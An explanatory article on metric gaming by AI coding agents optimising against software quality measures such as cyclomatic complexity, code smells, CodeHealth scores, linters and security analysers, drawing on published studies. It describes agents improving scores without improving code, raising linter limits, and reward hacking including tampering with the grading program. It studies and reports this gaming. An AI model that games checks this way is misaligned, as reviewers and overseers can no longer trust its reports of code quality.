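# Metric gaming when AI agents optimise against software quality measures

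## Code quality measures and the agents that read them

A code quality measure is a number, or a list of findings, that a program computes from source code to indicate how good the code is. Software teams have used such measures for decades to find the parts of a system that need attention. Some teams now also give them to coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit them, run tools and decide their next step with little or no human input during the run. An agent can receive measurements while it is still working, which is called in-run feedback. Its changes may also have to pass a quality gate, an automatic check that blocks any change whose measurements miss a set threshold. Developers can also reward good measurements when they train the model. In each case, the agent is under pressure to improve the measurement, which it can do without improving the code.

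*From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) describes a simple version of the arrangement. An agent gets one source file and an instruction to make it more maintainable. It reads the file and calls a tool, which returns a list of suspected design problems and a score from 1 to 10. The agent then rewrites the file and calls the tool again, repeating this until the tool lists no more problems.

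Suppose one such run raises a file's score from 7 to 9. A 120-line function has been split into nine short ones, and the tests still pass. A reviewer deciding whether to accept the change wants to know whether the file will be easier for a colleague to alter later. The 9 is weaker evidence of that than it appears, because the agent kept editing until the score was good. The nine functions may be nine clear steps, or they may be the same tangled logic spread over nine places.

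### Working code and changeable code

The reviewer is dealing with two properties. The first is behaviour, which is what the program does when it runs. She can test it by choosing an input, writing down the output she expects, running the code and comparing the results. A test suite covers only the inputs that somebody thought of, so a pass is not proof, and Hagatulah and colleagues treat their pass rate as a proxy for preserved behaviour. But tests check behaviour directly, so if a sound test fails, the code is wrong.

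Maintainability is how easily and safely people or agents can understand the code and change it later. Running the program today can't test this, because maintainability concerns changes that nobody has requested yet. The closest thing to a direct test is to request a change and record how long it takes and what it breaks. Even then, the result depends on who makes the change and which change they make. For example, it may be easy to add a new currency to a billing module but very hard to add a new tax rule.

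Ordinary tests do not show whether code is maintainable. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) points out that a passing test suite does not reveal growing complexity or untested code, and that these weaknesses remain while agents build on top of them. Teams therefore use proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for properties that are hard to measure directly. Most code quality measures are proxies for maintainability.

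### The kinds of measure

The most familiar measures come from static analysis, which inspects source code automatically without running it. A linter is a static analyser that checks code against a list of rules and prints a finding for each breach, such as "line 14: variable assigned but never used". Pylint does this for Python and SonarQube for many languages, while CodeQL looks mainly for security flaws. A count of warnings gives every finding the same weight, although an unused import only slows the next reader by a second or two and a database query that includes unchecked user input may let an attacker in.

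Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a function. For simple code it is one more than the number of decision points, the places where execution can go two ways. The following function adds up a surcharge on heavy parcels:

```python
def surcharge(parcels):
    total = 0
    for parcel in parcels:
        if parcel.weight > 20:
            total += 15
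    return total
```

The `for` is a decision point (is there another parcel?) and so is the `if`, which makes the complexity 3. McCabe's formal definition gives the same figure. It treats the function as a graph, with blocks of code as nodes and the possible steps from one block to the next as edges. The complexity of a single function is the number of edges minus the number of nodes, plus two. This function has five blocks (set the total to zero, fetch the next parcel, compare its weight, add 15, return) and six steps between them, and 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. If the surcharge applied only to parcels that were heavy and also unpaid, the compound condition would raise the complexity to 4, although some tools don't count the extra decision.

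McCabe advised programmers to split any module whose complexity exceeded 10. Chapados and colleagues gave their agents a limit of 6. Both figures are conventions. The count covers only branching, so renaming `parcels` to `q` and `total` to `x7` leaves the complexity at 3 but makes the code slower to read.

A code smell is a pattern that often signals a design problem. Some smells have almost self-explanatory names, such as Large Method, Code Duplication and Excess Arguments (a function that needs too many separate inputs). Deep, Nested Complexity refers to conditions inside conditions inside loops. Primitive Obsession means passing around plain strings and numbers where the program should define its own types, so that the compiler treats a customer number and a phone number as the same type. A smell does not always indicate a problem. A 200-line function that only lists the postal format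 of each country is a Large Method by any threshold, but it may be the easiest part of the system to change.

Composite scores combine many findings into one number. The Maintainability Index, an older example, is a fixed formula based on size and complexity. CodeHealth is a newer score from the Swedish company CodeScene, where Borg, who co-wrote *From Cosmetic to Structural*, works. It rates a file from 1 (severely degraded) to 10 (perfectly healthy) according to the code smells in it and their severity. CodeScene says the score draws on more than 25 factors and cites research that links them to bugs and slower development. The company also offers automated reviews of pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a merge), in which a team's goals for the code can serve as a quality gate.

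A single score suits a dashboard and lets a manager compare a hundred files at a glance. But two files that score 7 can have quite different problems, and a rise from 7 to 9 does not show which problems were fixed or whether milder ones replaced them. Anyone who wants to know that has to check the list of code smells.

Unlike the other measures, test coverage requires running the code. It is the share of the code that the tests execute. The body of `surcharge` has five lines. A test with an empty list executes three of them, for a coverage of 60%, and a test with a single parcel of 30 kilograms executes all five, for 100%. Neither test tries a light parcel, so both would still pass if a programmer had typed `> 2` instead of `> 20`. A test that executed every line but never checked the result would also get 100%. Coverage is useful for finding lines that no test has executed, but it is much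 weaker evidence about the rest.

### What a coding agent does in a run

A language model takes in text and produces text. To make it an agent, developers wrap it in a harness, a program that supplies tools and carries out the model's requests. The harness sends the model its context, which is the text it has to work from: the task, the files it has opened and the results of earlier steps. The model produces a next step, such as a request to open a file, overwrite it or run the tests. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a request, or until the run exhausts its budget.

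An agent receives a quality report as text, and requesting it is one of two ways to get it. In the set-up of Hagatulah and colleagues, the agent requests reports from CodeScene's analyser through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models. One tool, `code_health_review`, returns the file's score and the category, severity and location of each smell. A second returns only the score. A third returns a general description of how CodeHealth works, which the agent can read before it edits the code.

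The other way is for the harness to deliver the report unasked. Chapados and colleagues built a harness that measures the changed functions after each turn in which the agent changes code, then puts a message into the context before the model's next step. One message from their runs lists the function `attrib` with its file and line, followed by "cyclomatic complexity 18 (limit 6)". A short introduction explains that higher complexity usually makes a function harder to understand, test and modify safely. General advice on tidying code follows, with a warning against arbitrary one-line wrappers and a reminder that correctness comes first.

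Such a message gives an exact measurement, down to the line of the file, but explains its purpose in a few sentences of prose. The agent can immediately check whether the measurement has fallen from 18 to 6, but it has no comparable way to check whether `attrib` has become easier to modify safely. The instructions in the CodeScene loop also make the measurement the stopping rule, requiring the agent to finish when the tool reports no more smells.

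### Goodhart's law

The worry about turning a measurement into an objective is much older than coding agents, and its best-known statement comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England from 1968, recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that the Bank asked him to find out whether the demand for money, meaning the amount people hold, could be reliably predicted from their incomes and interest rates. The British data available in 1970 suggested that it could. The Bank used this result as one argument for abolishing its direct controls on bank lending. If the relation was stable, the Bank could control the quantity of money by changing interest rates and did not need lending ceilings.

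The new regime began in 1971. By 1973 broad money, a total that includes interest-bearing bank deposits, had grown far faster than the relation predicted. Goodhart thinks the change of regime itself explains a large part of this growth, which critics blamed on lax policy. The change encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates. They bid so hard that some customers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight away, which increased the broad money total without financing any spending.

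A narrower total, which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, kept its old relation throughout. Goodhart also noticed that in most other developed countries, the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the total the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. He put this observation in what he calls a jocular footnote to a 1975 conference paper, and it made him famous, which slightly bemused him.

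*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) gives the law in its usual form, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Most people know it through the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later paraphrase, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The paraphrase is catchier, but the original is more careful in ways worth keeping, because it concerns a relation between two things and describes a tendency.

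In software, the relation is that functions with low complexity are usually easier to change. To the extent that it holds, it holds for the code in which people observed it, most of which was written by programmers who weren't focused on the complexity count. An agent that edits a function until the count falls below 6 produces code by a different process, so we can't assume that the relation still fully holds. It might hold quite well, since splitting a bloated function into sensible parts both lowers its complexity and helps the next reader. How far it holds depends on the measure, the agent and the amount of optimisation pressure, and only experiments can settle it.

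### Metric gaming

Metric gaming is changing code so that its score improves more than the property the score stands for. It need not be deliberate. In 1972, British banks competing for market share changed the meaning of a money statistic as a side effect. A developer who hides a complicated condition to get past a quality gate has gamed the metric, and so has an agent that follows a request to lower complexity as literally as it can, if the code is no easier to change afterwards. Their motives differ, but the next person to work on the code has the same problem.

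Leaving motive out is practical because a reviewer can compare two versions of a file but cannot reliably establish what, if anything, an agent intended. It also makes gaming a matter of degree. If a file's score rises from 7 to 9 and the file is easier to work on, but by less than two points would suggest, part of the gain is real and part is gaming. Reward hacking, a neighbouring term from machine learning, means obtaining a high reward by a route that the reward's designer did not intend. It overlaps with metric gaming when a quality score serves as the reward, but it also covers tricks unrelated to the code's quality, such as tampering with the grading program.

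The definition is awkward to apply because it compares two quantities, only one of which is measured. Hagatulah and colleagues' agent aims to raise CodeHealth during the run, so they interpret a higher score afterwards as an improvement under CodeScene's rules and do not claim that the code is more maintainable in general. A reviewer who wants to make that broader claim needs evidence other than the score the agent was trying to raise.

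## How people and agents use the same score

A person can choose whether to act on a warning in a quality report, but an agent usually has instructions to act on it.

### One warning in two workflows

Suppose a linter prints one line about a billing system: "`read_invoice`: cyclomatic complexity 18 (limit 10)". A developer who sees this warning must first decide whether it matters, and most of the information she needs is not in the report. She may know that each branch handles one supplier's odd file format and that nobody has had to change the function for two years, so she ignores the warning. If her team is going to replace the import system in the spring, she postpones the work. If the last three billing bugs came from this function, she fixes the problem. The fix may belong in another module, if the branches exist only because that module passes on dates in four formats.

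An agent told to clear the report starts from the warning. It opens the file, moves some branches into helper functions and runs the linter again. The complexity is now 11, so it moves one more branch and stops when the warning disappears. The developer might have done the same. But the agent has no information about the suppliers, the replacement or the bugs unless somebody has written it down where the agent will read it, and it would fail its task if it left the function alone.

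Doernenburg (2026), in *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, describes a compiler error that he and an AI agent fixed differently. He was using the agent to add support for GitLab, a code-hosting service, to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows whether a team's automated builds have succeeded. A request to GitLab can carry an access token but doesn't have to. The agent had written functions that required one, so the compiler rejected later code that passed them a token that might be absent. Doernenburg pasted the error message into Windsurf, a coding tool running Claude Sonnet 3.5. It changed the line where the error appeared to pass an empty string whenever there was no token. Doernenburg instead declared the token optional in the function, which takes one question mark.

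Both repairs reduce the number of compiler errors to zero. After the first, however, the program uses an empty string to mean "no token", even though it already had a proper way to express that, and every other call to the function needs the same patch. The existing GitHub code showed that the token was meant to be optional, but the error message pointed only to the line that failed. Doernenburg calls his account an anecdote, and Sonnet 3.5 is a 2024 model. With Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5, he got better code with less prompting, though he still wouldn't call it high quality.

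### A complexity limit at curl

People also work towards scores. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over networks, describes doing so in *Decomplexification* (2025). In 2024 he added a graph to curl's public dashboard that plotted the cyclomatic complexity of the worst function and the 99th percentile over time. The scores came from pmccabe, a tool that measures the complexity of every function in a C codebase. He admits that he felt the urge to act because the graph looked bad. He refactored a few of the most complex functions, which roughly halved the worst score from over 350, and then did no more of this work for some months.

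When Stenberg came back to the scores, the worst function was at 196 and seven were above 100. He proposed a project-wide limit of 100, which is ten times McCabe's figure and which he didn't consider very aggressive. By 28 May 2025 no function exceeded the limit, and a script now fails any proposed change that would push one over it. He also tracks the average function score weighted by lines of code, which has more than halved since 2022. The two worst remaining functions score exactly 100 and 99. That may be chance, or some of the rewriting may have stopped as soon as a function met the limit.

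In the comments, György Kovács quoted Goodhart's law and gave the example of splitting a function of complexity 100 into twenty functions of complexity 5. The per-function numbers would look much better, but readers would have to trace the logic through several layers of calls. He asked whether curl had a second metric to counterbalance the first. Stenberg replied that it had only manual review and common sense, and added that splitting functions this way was hardly the only way to write crazy code. A commenter who works on haproxy, another long-lived C program, said from experience that splitting a function in the wrong places leaves vaguely named, single-use functions that exist only to make the original shorter.

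Manual review at curl is a real constraint, even if Stenberg's answer sounds thin. The pace of the work was another, since nobody had to reach the target score the same day. He writes that he had thought several of the complex functions could not be improved, until "background processing" in a few people's heads produced a way to divide them. He also did not treat the score as a count of bugs. When another reader asked whether the complex functions had contained more of them, he answered that someone who loses track while reading a complex function may well put the bug somewhere else, for example in the code that handles its result. He offers no measurement of whether curl has become easier to change.

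### How developers treat warnings

Few reports get as much attention as curl's graph did. Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers. All of them thought static analysis was beneficial, but false positives, findings that don't correspond to a real problem, put them off using it. *Sorald* (2021), a paper about repairing SonarQube findings automatically, reviews several earlier studies and reports that developers repair only a small proportion of warnings. It gives two reasons: false positives, and developers' preference for warnings they already know how to fix, which may not be the most important. It also reports that developers avoid configuring an analyser to fail the build, because they would then have to deal with the warnings.

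Developers can also silence a warning. *Quieting the Static* (2023) examines suppressions in open-source projects, which are comments and settings that tell an analyser not to report a finding. It treats a suppression as a sign that the developer considered the warning not worth acting on, and notes that evaluations of static analysis have mostly overlooked the practice. Each suppressed warning lowers the count by one, whether it was a false positive or a real flaw. Suppressing a false positive makes the report more accurate, but suppressing a real flaw improves the score without changing the code, which is metric gaming by a person.

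Even when people do refactor, the measurements often don't improve. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 study of 23 projects by Diego Cedrim and colleagues, in which fewer than 10% of refactorings removed code smells and more than 30% introduced new ones.

The human workflow in the billing example is therefore an ideal. A more typical developer has little time, fixes a few familiar warnings and ignores the rest. By Goodhart's reasoning, this neglect at least helps keep the score informative.

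### Warning upkeep as work for agents

The best argument for giving this work to agents is that people often skip it. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), an article on martinfowler.com, describes an internal analytics dashboard that a developer rebuilt from scratch with several agents. The agents got almost no written guidance on code quality and instead worked with feedback during the run from automatic checks, including the linter ESLint.

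A linter's report is useful only if a team keeps it nearly empty, because otherwise new warnings get lost among old ones. Keeping it that way requires many small decisions. For example, one ESLint rule flags the TypeScript type `any`, which switches off type checking for a value, and someone has to decide whether a more specific type would help or only clutter the code. People find it tedious to make this decision case by case, but an agent can do it with little effort.

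The developer rewrote some of the linter's messages to include instructions for the agent. For warnings about `any`, the developer told the agent to decide whether to introduce a type and, if not, to suppress the warning with a comment giving its reason. For warnings about size limits, the developer allowed the agent to raise a limit slightly where refactoring was unnecessary or impossible. Raising a limit preserves more of the check than suppressing the warning, because the rule fires again if the code gets worse. The resulting exceptions also gave the developer a good place to start a code review, whereas a person who simply ignores a warning leaves no record of the decision.

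People can give an agent the option of leaving code alone if they word it carefully. The agents in this project often raised the limit on cyclomatic complexity, and did so only for this rule, although they proposed good refactorings when the developer pressed them. The developer later discovered that the complexity rule was the only one without a custom message, so the agents had no instruction that raising the limit should be a rare exception.

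Limits on the length of files and functions led the agents to break long pieces of code into smaller ones, often usefully. But in the code that renders the web pages, they began to pass values down through longer and longer chains of small components, each with a growing list of properties. The linter also did not flag a larger problem. When the developer changed how users choose a date range, the agents had to edit more than 40 files.

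A later review by Claude Opus 4.7 traced this to request parameters that the code repeated at every level. For that review, the model read the code and had detailed instructions on judging a design. In an earlier attempt, it had little guidance and worked from counts of the imports and calls between files. It listed two heavily used modules as serious problems, although the developer had created them on purpose. The later review recognised what both were for. An agent can evidently do some of the interpretation a bare number needs, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the better instructions from that of reading the code. The article covers one developer's work on one application and does not compare it with a version built without the checks. It also warns that a clean report can create an "illusion of quality".

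### What agents do without a score

Two studies of public GitHub repositories show how agents refactor in ordinary use. Both draw on AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests from five coding agents. They also both use RefactoringMiner, which compares two versions of a Java program and lists the refactorings, such as renaming a variable or moving a class. Neither study controlled what feedback the agents received, so some agents may have seen linter output.

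Horikawa and colleagues found 51,412 operations in 14,998 commits. Most of their analysis used the 32,611 operations in the 3,907 commits whose messages announced a refactoring. They call an operation low-level if it changes only the inside of a method, high-level if it changes only the outside (the name, the parameters or who may call it), and medium-level if it changes both. They took the shares for people from earlier research.

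| Level | Example | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Rename a variable | 27.6% | 24.4% |
| Medium | Extract part of a method into a new one | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| High | Move a class | 52.4% | 54.9% |

The differences are small. The first version of the paper reported a much wider gap, with 35.8% of the agents' operations at the low level. Hagatulah and colleagues describe agents' refactoring as skewed towards renaming and type changes, but the current figures support only a slight skew. The levels are also a poor guide to design work, because adding an annotation to a method (a label such as `@Nullable` that compilers and other tools read) counts as high-level.

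Agents and people differ more in the stated purposes of their refactoring. Horikawa and colleagues had a language model classify the purpose of each agent commit from its message, the title of its pull request and the refactoring operations in it. The purpose was maintainability in 52.5% of the agents' commits, against 11.7% in older data on human refactoring. Removing duplicated code accounted for 1.1%, against 13.7% for people. However, "maintainability" was a loose label, involved in 8 of the 12 cases where two human checkers disagreed. The median commit left the number of code smells unchanged, while the mean fell because a few commits removed many. The other commits may still have been useful, since counting code smells doesn't capture improvements such as clearer names.

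In *How do Agents Refactor*, Ottenhof, Penner and colleagues (2026) report a much sharper contrast between agents and developers. They compared 86 Java projects in which agents had worked with 86 that had not been updated since January 2021, so agents had almost certainly not worked on them. The agents made 36,196 refactoring operations in 413 commits, and the developers made 17,523 in 1,142 commits. Three kinds of annotation edit accounted for 46% of the agents' operations. The developers' most common operations, changing which code can access an attribute and moving a class, each accounted for about 6% of theirs.

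This contrast depends heavily on 22 commits. Claude Code made 16,780 of the agents' operations in those commits, and over 91% of them were annotation edits, apparently made in large batches. The same three kinds of edit make up only about 7% of the other agents' operations. The paper describes the refactoring of GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex as closer to that of the developers. These totals therefore don't support a general conclusion that agents annotate code while people restructure it.

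The developers' refactoring commits did not reduce code smells either. The mean count rose from 44.2 before a commit to 46.6 after it, with a median change of zero. Cursor was the only agent whose commits added significantly more smells than the developers' did, and that result comes from seven commits. Refactoring commits may also contain other changes, so the refactoring may not have caused the increase.

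Hagatulah and colleagues tested what a score changes by giving the same agent the same files with and without one. With the score, the agent moved from mostly superficial edits to structural ones.

### Four places for a measure

How hard an optimiser presses on a measure depends on where a team puts it.

| Place | Who interprets the measurement | Attempts | What limits the optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
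| Report to a person | A developer, who may decide that it doesn't matter | Few, often over weeks | Time, boredom and colleagues who review the change |
| In-run feedback | The agent, using what is in its context | As many as the run's budget allows | The budget, the stopping rule, the tests and any permission to make exceptions |
| Quality gate | Nobody when the check runs; a person chose the threshold earlier | One per submission, usually with free resubmission | The threshold, since nothing rewards going past it, and any review that follows |
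| Training reward | The training algorithm, which turns it into changes to the model | Often many thousands, across many tasks | Other parts of the reward, such as tests, and the length of the training |

The number of attempts matters because an optimiser keeps the edits that score well. Suppose one candidate edit in a hundred improves the score without helping anyone who reads the code, and attempts are independent. A developer who tries three edits has a 3% chance of finding such an edit. An agent that tries fifty has a chance of about 40%, and a training process that samples 10,000 would reward about a hundred such edits on average. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent sees each result before it makes the next edit, and this feedback can lead it either to a better design or directly to an edit that only improves the score.

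A measure can also move from one use to another. At curl, complexity began as a graph for people to look at and became a gate once the worst functions were gone. A gate at 100 puts no pressure on functions that score 100 or less, so it distorts less of the codebase than an instruction to get every function's score as low as possible. But if an agent can read why its code failed the gate and submit again, the gate becomes another source of in-run feedback. The dashboard project in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* ran the same checks during the coding session and again after the agent's changes were merged into the main codebase.

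Neither arrangement guarantees that a person will question the measure. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build agents for software work and surveyed another 80. One problem they report is that teams come to treat the tests meant to judge an agent as the definition of correct behaviour because those tests exist. Teams can treat a complexity threshold the same way, particularly if the person who chose it has left.

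Gaming a measure has the widest effect when training rewards it, because the model becomes more likely to make the same kind of edit in later runs, including runs for teams that have never used the measure. Gaming during a single run damages only the files the agent edited, and a reviewer can reject the change.

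## Choosing a measure by what it predicts

A score can mislead an agent even when nobody games it, because it may never have had much to do with maintainability. A team should find out what a score predicts before giving it to an agent. The outcomes that matter are how many defects people later find in the code, how long changes take, and whether the next person or agent to work on the code succeeds. None of these depends on the tool that computed the score, so they can serve as evidence about the score. The prediction should also hold among files of similar size, since large files have more of almost everything, including defects.

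### The case for CodeHealth

CodeHealth has better evidence of this kind than most scores. The main study is *Code Red* (2022), by Adam Tornhill, who founded CodeScene, and Markus Borg. They scored 30,737 files in 39 commercial codebases and linked the scores to version histories and to records in Jira, an issue tracker. Low-quality code contained 15 times more defects than high-quality code. Resolving an issue in it took 124% more development time on average, and the longest resolution times were nine times as long. Defects and extra development time cost teams money, and the data came from ordinary work rather than an experiment.

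Two later papers extend the case. In *Increasing, not Diminishing* (2024), Borg, Pruvost and colleagues fitted regressions to two public datasets and concluded that the benefit of a higher CodeHealth score grows towards the top of the scale. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), Borg, Hagatulah and colleagues had language models refactor 5,000 Python files from programming contests. The models preserved a file's behaviour more often when its CodeHealth was high.

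CodeScene sells the score, and its employees co-wrote all three papers. This doesn't justify dismissing data from 39 codebases, but a replication by a group with no financial interest in the score would add a lot. *Code Red* is also limited because it compares files that already existed, and low-scoring files may differ from high-scoring ones in age, length, how often people change them and how difficult their task is.

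### Size as a rival explanation

Length is the best studied of these differences. Suppose every file in a system has one defect per 100 lines. A file of 2,000 lines then has 20 defects and a file of 200 lines has 2. Overlong functions and deep nesting mostly turn up in the long file, so it gets the worse score. The score then "predicts" a tenfold difference in defects, although no line is riskier than any other. An agent that splits the long file into ten will improve the score, but the new files will still have 20 defects between them.

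El Emam and colleagues found this pattern in a large C++ system in 2001. Several measures of class design predicted which classes would have faults, but none did once the researchers controlled for class size. In *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Sjøberg and colleagues (2013) measured effort directly. They hired six developers to do maintenance tasks on four Java systems with the same functions and logged the time spent on each file. After they adjusted for file size and the number of changes, none of the 12 smells they examined was associated with significantly more effort. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving generated code, cites a newer comparison of 787,562 pairs of human and AI-written functions, in which complexity metrics carried little signal once size was controlled for.

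Controlling for size is a strict test, perhaps too strict, because tangled logic can make a file long, and the control then removes part of a real effect. But a score that adds no predictive power to a line count is a poor target for an agent, because the agent can easily redistribute lines.

The evidence for SonarQube's rules is weaker than for CodeHealth. In *Some SonarQube Issues Have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults and Changes* (2020), Lenarduzzi, Saarimäki and Taibi studied 33 Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation. Classes without any SonarQube issue changed slightly less often than classes with at least one, but the two groups did not differ in how prone they were to faults. The severity levels that SonarQube assigns often didn't fit the data. *Code Red* compared the bad end of a scale with the good end, whereas the Apache study counted a class with one trivial issue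 as affected, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other. The Apache result is more relevant to an agent told to clear every finding, though. Most of the findings such an agent clears will probably make no difference to faults.

### Later work on agent code

All this evidence except the function comparison concerns code that people wrote. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, test agent code by giving an agent more work to do on it. Their method, CodeThread, uses benchmark tasks in which an agent must resolve an issue in a real repository and tests check whether it succeeded. CodeThread empties a few functions, leaving their names and parameters, and an agent fills them in from a written description. The agent's version must pass the tests for existing behaviour and still fail the tests for the unresolved issue, so both versions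 give the same test results. The agent then tries to resolve the issue twice, once from the human code and once from the agent code. Apart from luck, any difference in success comes from who wrote those functions.

The study ran each of four models once per task and condition. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent built on agent code instead of human code. It covers the tasks on which all four models could be compared.

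| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success fell in 12 of the 16 cells. The FeatBench row means little because each task there accounts for over six points, but GLM's 13.1-point drop on SWE-Bench Pro represents 34 of 259 tasks. The two outcomes differed in 454 of the study's pairs of runs, which numbered about 2,560. In those 454 pairs, the run on human code succeeded 64% of the time and the run on agent code 36%, which amounts to a net drop in success of about five percentage points across all pairs. The average drop was largest for refactoring tasks (8.2 points) and smallest for bug fixes (4.1).

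Patel and colleagues then asked what separated the cases that only the human code won from those that only the agent code won, using the 405 cases with complete data. They tested measures including cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity (which also penalises nesting), Halstead volume (based on counts of operators and operands) and lines of code. None of these, measured on the functions the agent inherited, helped to explain which code won. For cyclomatic complexity, the odds ratio was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.61), where 1 means no relation.

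Changes to input checks and error handling did help predict the outcome. Where the agent's version had altered them, the odds that only the run on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high. For example, a person may write `rates[currency]` where an agent writes `rates.get(currency)`. If the currency is missing, the person's line raises an error, while the agent's line returns an empty value and lets the program continue. The two lines have the same complexity and almost the same length. The other significant predictors were task difficulty and how much more code the agent wrote in the second step when it started from agent code.

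Complexity could still be harmful despite these findings. The agent had to keep each function's name and parameters and received step-by-step instructions, so the larger design decisions were already made and the two versions could differ little in complexity. The confidence intervals are also wide enough to include a moderate effect. Changes in error handling explain little of the gap, since a language model attributed only 54 of 262 failures on agent code to them.

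The gap may also have causes other than maintainability. The people who wrote the tests for the follow-up issue could see the human code, and a test that expects an error will fail on code that continues without raising one. Some models may have seen the published fix in training, and that fix was written to fit the human version. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who plans to use complexity as a target, because agent code was harder to build on and the usual measures didn't show where.

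### Pylint against the Maintainability Index

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows agents over a longer stretch of work. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a Python project and ends at a version that is, on average, 233 days and 71 commits newer. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, another changes the code, and they repeat this for up to 20 rounds. The main score, EvoScore, is based on how many tests pass after each round. It can give later rounds more weight, on the reasoning that poor early decisions make later work fail.

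The researchers also used two static measures to compare the agents' code with the human code on the tasks that the agents solved. Code from 15 of the 20 models scored higher than the human code on Pylint, but code from all 20 scored lower on the Maintainability Index, the older formula based on size and complexity.

Chen and colleagues attribute the split to what each measure covers. Pylint checks conventions such as line length and naming, which are explicit and local, so a model can learn them from examples. The Maintainability Index reflects the structure of the code, which the researchers think models learn less well. They also found that all 20 models changed fewer lines than the human developers, and suggest the developers used the extra lines for abstraction and modularity.

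That explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it, and the low index may result as much from the prompt as from the models. The prompt told the programming agent to make only the changes that the requirements needed. The human developers had no such instruction, and over several months some of them presumably tidied code that wasn't causing any test to fail. An agent that adds new behaviour to existing functions, as the prompt encourages, will change few lines and make those functions longer and more complex.

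The Maintainability Index may be no better than Pylint as a measure of maintainability. The paper reports EvoScore separately from both and does not test whether either predicts it. Kadam cites another study, MaintainCoder, in which the index and cyclomatic complexity moved in opposite directions, and some systems wrote code that had a high index but lost correctness when the requirements changed. Two measures that give conflicting results for the same code cannot both be good stand-ins for maintainability. A team using only Pylint would have concluded that most of the agents in the paper write cleaner code than people do.

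### Security analysers

Static analysers' security findings have done poorly when checked against tests, though they look like a safer target because an attack can confirm whether a vulnerability is real. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) reports that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. For each of three methods for getting language models to write secure code (SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec), the researchers divided the share of Python outputs that CodeQL classed as secure by the share that passed unit tests for both function and security. For PromSec the shares were 98.5% and 13.3%, a ratio of 7.4. For SafeCoder they were 64.8% and 3.0%, a ratio of 21.6.

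PromSec's ratio of seven mixes two kinds of failure. Sixty per cent of its outputs did not work, which CodeQL does not check. Of the 40% that did, a third passed the tests, so on working code the overestimate is closer to three times than seven. SafeCoder's ratio of 21 is even less reliable. Tessa and colleagues report that 3.0% of its outputs pass the tests, but that 10.2% pass the tests and also satisfy every analyser. The stricter count can't be higher, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong or measure something else. Using 10.2% lowers the ratio to about six. The methods also ran on old models, of which GPT-3.5 Turbo is the best known.

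No single multiplier is very trustworthy, then, but other studies also found the analysers unreliable. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had people check 1,080 generated samples and found 61% of them secure. Semgrep, another analyser, rated 60% secure, but only 65% of its reports on individual samples matched the human verdict. For CodeQL the match was 61%, the same as for a tool that called every sample secure.

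The analysers also miss insecure programs in some sets and flag too many secure ones in others. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) looked only at programs that worked. On one benchmark, between 62% and 87% of them failed a security test, but the analysers flagged only about 5%. Elsewhere the analysers flagged at least three-quarters of the working programs, and a flagged program was only about 1.05 times as likely to be insecure as working programs overall. An agent that fixed only what was flagged would leave most of the vulnerabilities in place in the first case and rewrite a lot of safe code in the second, and each rewrite could break something.

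### Language models as readability judges

Static measures can't distinguish good names from bad ones, so some researchers ask a language model to rate readability instead. Kadam warns that such ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.02 for Python and 0.25 for Java, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. The figures come from the CoReEval benchmark, introduced in *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025). An older statistical model, which rates code from features such as line length, had a correlation of 0.31 for Java.

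The language-model judges do respond to readability, despite the correlation of 0.02. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), nine language models rated code before and after researchers removed the comments, obscured the names or refactored away code smells, and all nine responded to the changes. Part of the problem is that the human ratings are inconsistent. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* found that up to a third of the developer evaluations in existing datasets contradict themselves. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) reviews earlier research in which individual raters correlated at only about 0.5 with the average rating. This disagreement limits how closely any judge can match the human ratings, but it doesn't explain why the language models did worse than a simple statistical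 model on Java.

A judge that responds to real changes in quality may also respond to superficial ones. Kadam cites a study in which every judge changed its scores after edits such as adding comments or renaming variables. This adds a little noise to a comparison between two versions that a person wrote. But an agent that can submit fifty versions may learn which edits raise the score and keep making them.

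### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

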